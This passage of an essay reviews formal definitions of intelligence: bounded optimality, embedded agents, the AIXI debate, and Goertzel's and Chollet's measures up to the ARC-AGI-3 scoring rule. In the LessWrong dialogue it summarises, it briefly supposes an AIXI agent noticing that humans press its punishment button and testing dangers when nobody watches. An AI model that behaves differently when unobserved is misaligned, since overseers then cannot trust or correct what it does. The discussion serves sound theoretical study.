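$V^*$ is a program's lowest score in any environment of complexity $n$, and $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster or given $k$ times more memory. The definition requires that, for every sufficiently large $n$, the program's worst-case score on the better machine is at least as high as any rival's on the original machine. It uses a faster machine instead of giving the program extra time because each program controls how long it computes. The optimal algorithms of ordinary complexity theory are a special case.

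The definition lets a designer prove that a program is basically sound without finding the exact optimum for one processor, but it does not guarantee that the program will stay optimal on faster hardware. A program that runs only the 5-second procedure passes the test on the original machine with the 6-second deadline, because no other program does better there. It fails on the processor that is 20% faster, because no further increase in speed can raise its quality above 0.5. Russell and Subramanian speculate that designs will be stable over a fairly wide range of speeds and sizes, provided the machine is neither so small that slight changes alter the best design nor so powerful that it can compute the rational choice.

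A program that can make use of extra speed is more robust. Russell and Subramanian build a *universal* program by taking the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and running them one after another. With the three procedures above, it runs nothing, then the 2-second procedure twice, then the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the best pair for the uncertain deadline reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and 0.5 after 7. So whenever the deadline comes, the universal program on the faster machine has an answer at least as good as the pair's on the original.

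The factor of four comes from doubling the time limits. The limits up to any point add up to less than twice the last one, which may itself be almost twice as long as the task needed. The designer needs a faster machine but no longer has to know how likely each deadline is. The program still needs a way to stop, either a signal at the deadline or a target quality that someone sets in advance.

As Russell and Subramanian acknowledge, the guarantee means little if $k$ is enormous. The invariance theorem has the same weakness when the extra program is very long. The factor $k$ also applies only to speed or memory, and a faster processor would not help the robot in the corridor whose body can only step right.

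### What the designer has to supply

The machine, the environments and the utility function together determine which program is best, so bounded optimality is objective in the weakest of the three senses distinguished earlier. It also avoids the main difficulty with universal intelligence, because $M$ is the computer that runs the agent, not a reference machine chosen to measure simplicity. The weights $p(E)$ need not depend on program length, so changing how environments are described makes no difference as long as the weights stay the same.

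But the weights and the utility function still have to be specified. In the mail sorter, a correct delivery scores 1 and a misdirected letter 0, and the operator chooses the score for rejecting a letter. Suppose the deadline is uncertain, as before. If rejecting a letter scores 0, the 5-second procedure is an optimal program. If rejecting scores 0.6, the machine should reject by default and run only the 7-second procedure, for an expected score of 0.63. The other two procedures are no longer worth running because their answers have a lower expected score than a rejection.

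An operator can time letters as they arrive, but it is harder to say which problems a generally intelligent agent should expect. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who otherwise considers bounded optimality the right goal for agent design, points out that the choice isn't obvious. The worst-case version of asymptotic bounded optimality needs no probabilities, but the designer still has to choose a class of environments and a measure of their complexity.

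If one list of networks has at least as good an answer ready as another at every moment, it scores at least as well under every distribution of deadlines. Many pairs of lists cannot be ranked this way. The 5-second procedure has a better answer than the 7-second one between the fifth and seventh seconds and a worse one afterwards, so the better choice depends on when deadlines tend to fall.

Researchers working later on *resource rationality*, which extends the idea to human and animal minds, openly accept this dependence. In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) makes the best an agent can do conditional on its limits and on what it means for things to go well. The utilities may come from an experimenter's scoring rule, evolutionary fitness, pleasure, the agent's own preferences or a theory of what is objectively good. Behaviour that is optimal on one of these scales can be poor on another.

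Icard scores a program $\pi$ by

$$\mathcal{V}(\pi)=U(\pi)-C(\pi),$$

where $U$ measures how well the agent does at its task and $C$ is the cost of the computation. This cost is the value of whatever else the agent could have done with the same time, energy or memory. It is rarely possible to measure that directly, so researchers often count something like steps or energy and estimate from data how much each unit is worth. Russell and Subramanian do not need this conversion because time matters in their examples only through the deadlines and costs that the task itself imposes. Icard also allows a version without it, in which the theorist simply lists the feasible programs and compares how well they do.

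The theorist also has to decide what belongs to the machine. In the mail-sorting example, $M$ can run only lists of the available networks, and the chosen program is the best such list. Other software on the same chip might do better by letting one network reuse another's results, a possibility Russell and Subramanian leave for future work. The boundary is harder to draw in people. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* observes that most theories of this kind treat an agent's limits as fixed, whereas people can reduce their limits by learning, sometimes at the expense of immediate reward. Time spent training a person's eyesight looks like a waste if their current eyesight is treated as part of the machine, but it may be part of the best program if they can improve it.

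Even when all of this is settled, the optimum may be out of reach. Das notes that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent will typically be intractable, because the computation needed grows too fast to be practical. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that evolution would also have to solve an intractable problem to produce resource-rational minds. Icard replies that the standard is for assessing an agent from outside and does not require the agent to calculate the optimum. This is a good defence of the definition, but the intractability results still weaken the case for assuming that human minds meet the standard. They also make it hard to say how close a complex program comes to the best its machine allows.

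### Thermostats and burned-in programs

A thermostat chip with no memory that reads "cold" or "warm" and switches a heater on or off has four possible programs: always on, always off, on only when cold, and on only when warm. It is easy to check that "on only when cold" is the best one for keeping a room comfortable, so a thermostat that runs it is bounded-optimal. A chess program that beats grandmasters is very unlikely to be the best of the $2^{2^{26}}$ programs that fit in its computer. If intelligence meant being the best program for one's machine, the thermostat would be fully intelligent but the chess program would not.

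An even simpler chip, with one program permanently burned into it, is like the robot bolted to the floor in that its only program is optimal in every environment and under every utility function. This optimum requires no chosen weights, so it is objective in the most demanding sense, but only because the chip can run no other program. Asymptotic bounded optimality does not exclude this case either, since the program meets its condition with $k=1$.

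Russell and Subramanian come closest to an answer by restricting the scope of their claim. They propose bounded optimality as a way to characterise artificial intelligence "particularly in the context of complex task environments and reasonably powerful computing devices," but they do not say how complex or how powerful. They also offer it as a goal for designers, not as a scale for comparing agents. For an engineer who has to use the thermostat chip, bounded optimality correctly implies that the software needs no more work.

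Later writers mostly apply the standard to rationality or correctness. Icard builds resource rationality on a "thin" conception of rationality, which requires only that an agent act in the way that best leads to what is good for it. Engineers use much the same conception when they design a controller for stormwater pumps and valves, though Icard concedes that calling this "rational" may sound like an abuse of language. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests judging an AI agent's decision by the information, time and resources then available to it. A thermostat can do well by either standard without being intelligent, but this is less of a problem when the standard isn't meant to define intelligence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some philosophical theories adjust the standard to fit an agent's limits,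 while others use the same limits to show that agents cannot meet it.

Requiring a wide range of environments isn't enough to exclude the thermostat if the rating is still relative to the machine, because for any set of environments, however varied, one of the chip's four programs will be the best. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a resource-bounded capacity to improve prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments. By this definition the thermostat does badly because it achieves little outside its narrow task, even though it makes full use of its chip.

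As with the two robots in the corridor, one can report both a program's score $V$ and the gap between that score and the best its machine allows. Over a wide range of tasks, the thermostat would have a low score and no gap, while a more capable system could have a high score and a large gap. The score is closer to what most people mean by general intelligence, but it requires the same weighted set of environments for every machine. Universal intelligence provides one, and Orseau and Ring later combined universal intelligence with bounded optimality.

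## Agents computed by the world they act in

Universal intelligence and bounded optimality both assume that something outside the environment runs the agent, so nothing in the environment can wipe the agent's memory, damage its processor or destroy it. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent built on this assumption may take serious risks, because it does not recognise that outside events could alter its memory or computing device. They removed the assumption in stages and arrived at a definition in which the designer controls only the agent's starting code.

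### From self-modification to full embedding

Orseau and Ring first combine Legg's measure with Russell's. The agent is a program that, together with its working memory, must fit into $\tilde l$ bits, and it can run for $\tilde t$ computation steps per turn. On each turn it outputs an action and the program that will run on the next turn. This may be the same program with the latest observation written into it, or a completely different one. If time runs out, default values replace the missing output. The best agent is the starting program with the highest expected score over the weighted environments, so its score depends on how well it chooses its successors as well as its actions. An ordinary computer could run this program, although no algorithm can find it in general.

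*Space embedding* lets the environment rewrite the agent's program, which so far only the agent could do. The agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs. It may return the proposal unchanged, flip a bit or substitute a different program. Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. Unlike AIXI, a space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will update its code or give it new sensors. But a separate, infinitely fast device still runs the code, so thinking takes no time.

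*Space-time embedding* removes this device. The environment's own laws carry out the agent's computation, much as the laws of physics carry out the computation in a chip. The designer no longer sets a time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent can do. The agent may also be able to improve its own hardware by acting on the world around it. Orseau and Ring's final definition is

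$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),$$

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi_1$ is the agent's starting program, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs with at most $\tilde l$ bits.
- $\pi_t$ is the agent's whole content at step $t$, code and memory together, and $\Pi$ is the set of all possible contents, of any length.
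- $\pi_{<t}$ is the record of these contents before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ is the record up to and including it.
- $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the world produces $\pi_t$ after that record.
- $u$ is the utility function, which gives each record a score between 0 and 1.
- $\gamma_t$ is how much step $t$ counts. These weights add up to 1.

The value of a record is the expected utility of the next step, weighted by $\gamma_t$, plus the expected value of everything that follows. The formula has a single maximisation, over starting programs, whereas AIXI's has one for every turn. Once the starting program is chosen, the environment determines everything that happens. Orseau and Ring accept that on this view only the processes that write the starting program, such as programmers, exercise genuine choice, and add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

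The starting program needs a length limit because the best program might be infinitely long when nothing is yet known about the environment. As in bounded optimality, the limit also guarantees that a best program exists. Orseau and Ring interpret the limit, $\tilde l$, as the largest number of bits that the programmers are ready to write. Later programs need no such limit, since the world determines how much memory the agent gains or loses.

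### The heart and the gliders

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The starting program is a square of $\tilde l$ cells, so a limit of 10,000 bits gives the designer a 100-by-100 square. The cells around it can start in any state.

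One part of the agent's pattern is its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart keeps its shape and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The optimal starting pattern is the one whose heart is expected to survive the most steps. If $\tilde l$ is large enough, this pattern may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways, but it need not contain the utility function.

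An optimal pattern can also be very simple. Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells. Each live cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block never changes unless something hits it. If the rest of the grid is empty, the block alone gets the highest possible score without computing anything. Like the thermostat in the previous section, it is optimal without being intelligent. A more capable pattern can do better only if $\rho$ gives enough weight to surroundings that threaten the heart.

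The ranking of two patterns can change even when the rules of Life stay the same. Suppose an armoured heart lasts 10 steps whether or not a glider is coming, while an unarmoured one lasts 1 step if a glider is coming and at least 100 if not. The chance of a glider is one half. If the first 100 steps count equally and later ones don't count, the armoured heart scores 0.10 and the unarmoured one about 0.51. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the armoured heart scores 0.999 and the unarmoured one about 0.75. The armoured heart also scores higher with equal weights if the chance of a glider exceeds about 91%. A starting arrangement of cells is therefore optimal for a given $\rho$, $u$, $\gamma$ and $\tilde l$.

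All four have to come from outside the formula. Somebody has to decide that the heart matters, rather than, say, the number of live cells on the whole grid. Orseau and Ring suggest taking a universal distribution for $\rho$ and biasing it with everything people know about the real world, which brings back the dependence on a reference machine. They would also accept an accurate model of the real world, although they call this arguably unrealistic and admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$. Unlike bounded optimality, the definition doesn't require the machine to be specified separately, because the machine is part of the world that $\rho$ describes.

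### No agent is best in every environment

Orseau and Ring report that under space embedding, where the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. Their one-line argument is that for any agent $\pi$, there is an environment that gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1 on every turn, so $\pi$ never catches up.

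An ordinary agent can't be best in every environment either, because its first action may be the wrong one, as in Leike and Hutter's heaven and hell environments. But an ordinary environment can respond only to what an agent does, so two programs that always act alike always earn the same reward. An environment with access to their code can reward them differently. Adding an idle instruction to $\pi$ would raise its reward from 0 to 1 without changing any of its actions. A rating of embedded agents therefore applies to a particular piece of code rather than to the policy it carries out. Like a rating of ordinary agents, it also needs weights on the environments.

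### Where the agent ends

The definition does not guarantee that an agent still exists after the first step. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear". The heart may drift away from the cells where it began. They suggest treating $\pi_t$ at later steps as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function uses, up to the entire environment.

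Suppose the utility is the number of live cells on the whole grid, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A starting pattern might send out one glider and then die. If the glider sets off a chain reaction that fills the grid with live cells, the pattern gets a high score, even though nothing resembling an agent survived. The formula rates the consequences of the bits placed in the world at the start. In the heart example, the utility function happens to follow something we would recognise as the agent's body, but the definition does not require this.

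Orseau and Ring say that their framework allows formal discussion of questions such as "Who is the agent?" and "What is an agent?", and that the equation precisely represents the goal of people trying to build general intelligence. This is a reasonable defence if the equation is for designers, who have to decide which program to write and may not care whether its successors count as the same agent. The defence is weaker if the equation is meant to measure intelligence, because unintelligent things can also have large consequences, such as a match dropped in a dry forest. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that the most extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they "are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence".

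One way to restore a boundary is to use the geometry of the world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, study worlds that can simulate any algorithm and in which, as in Life, each cell's next state depends only on nearby cells. Anything outside a patch of cells can therefore affect it only through the cells around it. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if these surrounding cells are exactly the agent's inputs, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary policy with memory in a partly observable environment. The usual separation of agent and environment is then a special case within an embedded world.

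This makes the boundary precise but does not determine which patch is the agent, because every finite patch, even an empty one, has surrounding cells. The patch is also a fixed set of cells, so a moving pattern, such as a glider, soon leaves it.

Lewandowski and colleagues also replace the utility function with *interactivity*, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. They measure complexity by program length and use the environment itself as the reference machine, which is an attractive way to avoid an arbitrary one. However, interactivity is still a goal that someone chose. The motionless block survives perfectly in an empty grid, but it would have little interactivity because its behaviour never becomes complex.

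### The complaint that AIXI is Cartesian

Critics of AIXI call it "Cartesian" because its formula separates the agent from the physical world, much as René Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances. The objection applies widely, since traditional models of rational action also treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment, as *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) observes. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, presents the case against AIXI as a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for the essay's author and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and "Xia", a fictional defender of AIXI.

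Rob's argument starts from the fact that AIXI's hypotheses are all programs that receive actions and return percepts. AIXI can learn to predict what a camera pointed at its own circuits will show. But in every future it considers, its next action comes from its full calculation, so it cannot represent the possibility that damage to the circuits would change or end that calculation. It might therefore drop an anvil on its head to see what happens. AIXItl, a version with limits on computing time and program length, has a similar problem because it is too large to be among its own hypotheses.

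Xia proposes several repairs:

- *Punish AIXI whenever it approaches danger.* Rob replies that it would learn what its programmers consider deadly, which may not be what is deadly. It may also notice that human hands press the punishment button, and test whether cliffs are safe when nobody is there.
- *Treat the end of its planning horizon as death.* Programmers set the horizon in advance, Rob answers, whereas an accident can happen at any time.
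- *Add a special "death" symbol to the possible percepts.* For any program that predicts this symbol after a lifetime of ordinary percepts, there is a simpler one that predicts more ordinary percepts. AIXI would therefore never strongly expect to die.
- *Rely on AIXI's range of hypotheses.* Xia argues that AIXI can consider any computable theory, including whatever theory a physically informed agent would use. Rob's answer is that such a theory must first predict better than its rivals, and some simpler program will always match its past successes while making different predictions about death.

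Rob is right that AIXI will not necessarily act on a hypothesis just because it is on the list. But his claim that AIXI destroys itself cannot be true for every reference machine, because it depends on which programs are simplest, and that varies with the machine. Leike and Hutter's construction provides a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment in which dropping the anvil ends all future reward. An AIXI with that machine would leave the anvil alone, although it would still not recognize that the anvil could stop it thinking.

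Another proposal connects AIXItl's output to its own source code so that it can modify itself. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, also on LessWrong, objects that the resulting system is no longer AIXItl. A commenter replied that it would still be AIXItl on the first time step, but expected it to do very badly because it starts without a good model of self-modification. The same difficulty arises in Orseau and Ring's definition, where only the starting program is sure to be the agent the designer intended.

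### Failures with proofs, and partial repairs

Wyeth and Hutter tried to replace such informal arguments with theorems. They examined *joint AIXI*, which applies the universal distribution to the whole history of actions and percepts instead of treating actions as inputs from outside. This is the most direct way to embed AIXI, and they report that researchers usually assumed without proof that it would fail. Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

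Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment that returns the agent's action, 0 or 1, as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture assigns to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks to zero. The ordinary AIXI mixture keeps this probability above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and has a positive weight. In the joint mixture, each action also counts as evidence about which program is generating the history, and no program can generate the sequence for which the probability shrinks to zero.

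The universal distribution loses some probability because programs can stop producing output. Rescaling it so that the probabilities of the next symbol always add up to 1 removes part of the problem. Joint AIXI's predictions then converge to the truth in every deterministic environment of the class, even with adversarial actions, as long as the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments but leave the question open. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself. The theorems therefore establish that prediction can fail in the worst case, but not whether AIXI would drop an anvil on itself.

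A *reflective oracle* addresses Rob's complaint that AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses. Normally, a program cannot always predict itself, because it could compute the prediction and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that can answer such a program at random. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program acts each way half the time, and a prediction of 50% is correct. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this device to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents whose beliefs range over the class. These agents can therefore have accurate beliefs about each other.

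The strategies are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, though it may never be able to tell how close they are. Wyeth and Hutter say that giving AIXI a reflective oracle resolves the problems they found in joint AIXI. The resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, which they call a serious limitation. The oracle therefore lets AIXI include itself among its hypotheses, but the model still leaves out the physical world's limits on computation, which Orseau and Ring's last stage includes.

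In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its future actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened" AIXI recalculates the actions it meant to take and can treat any difference from the actions it actually took as an effect of the environment. Another variant, *self-reflective AIXI*, uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together and plans only one step ahead. It can learn that a room interferes with its behaviour, because it does not assume it will control all its later actions.

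Predicting its own later behaviour can make an agent too cautious. Suppose a good swimmer wants to reach another island but would rather stay at home than drown. An agent that plans the whole trip jumps in and swims. An agent that only predicts its later behaviour may overestimate the chance that it will let itself sink, and so never jump in and find out. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally, but has since marked it as broken because of a gap in the proof.

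Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues had earlier defined Self-AIXI, which also predicts its own actions and plans one step ahead, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. They conjectured that, apart from some exotic cases, it meets a condition needed for convergence to optimal behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a counterexample based on Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors. For agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, there is a computable environment and a reference machine with which the agent never converges to the best response by its own beliefs, even though those beliefs give the truth a positive weight. The paper also has a positive convergence result for agents that plan further and further ahead.

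The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, again weighted by program length. The paper acknowledges that this replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary reference machine and encoding. But one of its theorems shows that, under every such choice, the prior never treats an agent and its surroundings as independent, because a program for a universe can be shorter if the two share code. An agent's own actions can therefore be evidence about the world around it. The choice of machine affects only how strong this connection is in a particular universe.

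## Intelligence relative to a range of tasks, and a test with fixed actions

Universal intelligence requires a weight for every computable environment, and Orseau and Ring's definition requires a probability for everything the world might do. Ben Goertzel's and François Chollet's definitions require less, because they measure intelligence relative to a set of tasks that a researcher chooses.

### Goertzel's weights on goals and environments

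Legg and Hutter's environments have their rewards built in, so a single set of weights covers both the world and what the agent should achieve in it. Goertzel separated the two in 2010. His *pragmatic general intelligence* gives a weight to each environment and another to each goal an agent might pursue there. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the definition as

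$$\Pi(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}.$$

Here $\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ for pursuing $g$ over a period $T$. The factor $\tau$ is 1 if the period is a sensible length for judging the goal and 0 if not. For example, ten minutes is long enough to judge how well someone makes tea but not how well they garden. As in universal intelligence, the agent picks its actions from a finite list.

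Suppose only cooking and chess count. A kitchen robot succeeds 80% of the time at cooking and 10% at chess, while a chess program always wins at chess and cannot cook. If cooking has a weight of 0.9 and chess 0.1, the robot scores 0.73 and the program 0.10. With the weights swapped, the robot scores 0.17 and the program 0.90. The researcher states the weights directly, so there is no reference machine. Goertzel's 2010 paper also describes a method for estimating these quantities by observing a real system in a real environment, so the weights can rest partly on evidence, though someone still has to decide which environment to observe.

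The second definition, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides by the resources used:

$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi)=\sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T,\,Q}\nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\frac{\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T},$$

where $\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)$ is the probability that the agent uses $Q$ units of resources. If the kitchen robot uses ten units on each task and the chess program uses one, their scores under the first set of weights become 0.073 and 0.10. The chess program now ranks higher, even though cooking counts nine times as much as chess.

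*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that universal intelligence ignores such differences. Legg and Hutter reply that if limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality, the definition need not mention it. This reply is weak because the environment in their formula waits for each action, however long it takes, so slow agents lose no rewards by being slow.

Dividing by resources can rate a nearly useless agent that uses very few resources above a capable one. An agent that earns 1% of the available reward with a thousandth of the resources scores ten times as high as an agent that earns all of it. The thermostat from the section on bounded optimality could do well on this measure. The formula also combines time, memory and energy into the single number $Q$, so someone has to decide how much memory is worth a second of computing. Goertzel mentions an alternative that treats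 each resource as a separate objective and looks for agents that are Pareto optimal. This needs no exchange rate between resources, but it leaves many agents unranked.

Goertzel measures generality separately, as the *intellectual breadth* of an agent. He calculates what share of the agent's weighted, resource-adjusted success comes from each combination of environment, goal and period, then takes the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly the success is distributed. With eight equally weighted combinations, an agent that performs equally in all of them has a breadth of 3 bits, whether it performs well or badly, and an agent that succeeds in only one has a breadth of 0. Goertzel accepts this separation of breadth from ability and doubts that any single number can capture intelligence in general.

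### Chollet's efficiency of learning

Pragmatic general intelligence rates how well an agent performs, regardless of how it acquired that ability. Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can make a system perform well on a known task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store a huge number of video game situations with the right action for each, and respond to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game. OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

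Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In his setup, an *intelligent system* trains on a task and produces a *skill program*, which then handles new situations without the system's help. When an engineer writes a program to solve one IQ puzzle, Chollet considers the engineer intelligent and the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. His formula, with slightly simplified notation, is

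$$I=\underset{T\in\text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}\Pr(C)\,\frac{D_{T,C}}{P_T+E_{T,C}}\right].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $T$ is a task in the chosen scope, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on solving it.
- $C$ is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. The sum covers every curriculum that leads the system to a solution, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability.
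- $P_T$ measures the system's *priors*, the share of the shortest solution that the system already contains before training.
- $E_{T,C}$ measures its *experience*, the relevant new information it receives in training, as a proportion of the shortest solution.
- $D_{T,C}$ is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the shortest solution still missing from the system's starting state combined with the shortest program that does best on the training situations.

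Chollet measures all three proportions using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program on a reference machine. Suppose the shortest solution to a task has 100 bits. A system starts with 20 of them and gets the other 80 from training, so $P_T=0.2$ and $E_{T,C}=0.8$. The shortest program that fits the training situations, combined with what the system started with, still lacks 40 bits of the solution, so $D_{T,C}=0.4$. The fraction in the formula is then 0.4. A slower learner that must see everything twice to learn it has $E_{T,C}=1.6$, because Chollet counts information as new until the system has learned it. Its fraction is about 0.22. If a developer builds in the whole solution, the generalisation difficulty and the score are both zero.

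Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. The point −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". A very short program can fit both by labelling a point "true" if it is greater than zero. But the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one would get it right. The shortest program that fits past data may therefore leave out information that becomes useful later.

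A second version of the formula replaces the threshold $\theta_T$ with the highest skill that the particular system can reach. Chollet usually prefers a fixed threshold, and recommends comparing systems by how efficiently they reach the same one. Neither version identifies a best possible learner, so the formula provides a scale without an optimum. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

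### Why Chollet rejects a universal scope

Chollet calls it "conceptually unsound" to aim for universal intelligence, and explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter. One of his reasons is the No Free Lunch theorem, which proves that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems if all problems count equally. An algorithm can beat chance only by suiting the problems it will face. The theorem does not refute Legg and Hutter, because they weight problems unequally, and Chollet acknowledges that the problems relevant to our universe are not equally weighted either. But like Hibbard's result, it shows why a measure needs unequal weights.

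Chollet also compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, a far wider range of activities than those that shaped the human body, but would not survive on Venus. He thinks human minds are specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, apparently because they can do it by eye. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can solve shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but are effectively helpless in four.

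These examples are good evidence that human intelligence is not universal, but a universal measure can still make sense even if people score badly on it, as Legg and Hutter suspect they might. Chollet's stronger argument is that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". IQ tests contain only tasks that people can do, and psychologists validate them against activities that people value, such as success at school. Chollet doubts that we would recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities had nothing in common with ours. He concludes that researchers should use human tasks as their scope, because these are the only ones they can currently assess meaningfully.

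### Does Chollet's measure depend on an encoding?

Bennett argues that Chollet's measure descends from Legg and Hutter's and calls both "highly subjective". He says both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, equate simplicity with generality, and treat intelligence as a property of software that interacts with the world through an interpreter. The next section covers the argument about software and interpreters.

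The claim about simplicity does not fit Chollet well. With the labelled points, a simple program fails where a longer one succeeds. Chollet also says a system that merely produces the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks with no generalisation difficulty.

Bennett is right about the dependence on Kolmogorov complexity, as an invented example shows. The task is to count the dots in a picture and draw that many mirror images of a shape. System A already knows how to mirror shapes, and system B already knows how to count. On a reference machine with a built-in counting command, counting takes 10 bits of the solution and mirroring takes 90. Suppose each system gets everything it lacks from training, and the shortest program that fits the training situations supplies half of what it lacks. A then has priors of 0.9, experience of 0.1 and a generalisation difficulty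 of 0.05, so its fraction is 0.05. B has priors of 0.1, experience of 0.9 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.45, so its fraction is 0.45. If the machine has a built-in mirroring command instead, the bit counts swap and so do the fractions.

The choice of machine usually matters less here than in universal intelligence, because Chollet uses complexity in ratios, not as an exponent. For a million-bit solution, a shift of 100 bits would change such a ratio by roughly a hundredth of a percentage point. For a puzzle whose solution has only a few hundred bits, the choice of machine could still determine the ranking.

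Chollet states most of these choices openly. He assumes a fixed reference machine and fixed sets of possible situations and responses, such as the sensor readings and movements of a particular robot. He calls the task values the "subjective frame of reference" of the definition and does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only true one. Bennett's criticism therefore applies to reading the measure as an absolute scale, which Chollet never intended.

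### ARC-AGI-3

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet instead created the ARC benchmarks, which test people and machines on unfamiliar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released the third generation in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It replaces the static puzzles of earlier versions with 135 turn-based games, each with several levels.

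On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move. Depending on the game, the moves may include five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell, for at most 4,102 moves in total. Players can also restart a level, which counts as an action according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). The game does not change while the player thinks, and thinking does not count as an action.

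*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that players have to work out what the actions do, which object they control and how to win. The official prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", and assumed only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and collide. They keep the games' descriptive names private because a name might give away the goal.

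Most of the games are private too, to stop developers from training on them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the designers checked whether two games were different enough by testing whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This makes the test depend slightly on the programming language again, since the language affects which games can enter the test.

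The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the player takes $a$, the level score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A player that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Without squaring, these scores would be 50% and 10%. Later levels count for more, and a cap prevents quick play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. In a game with five levels, a player that matches the baseline on the first four and fails the last gets 67% for the game. The final score is the average over all games.

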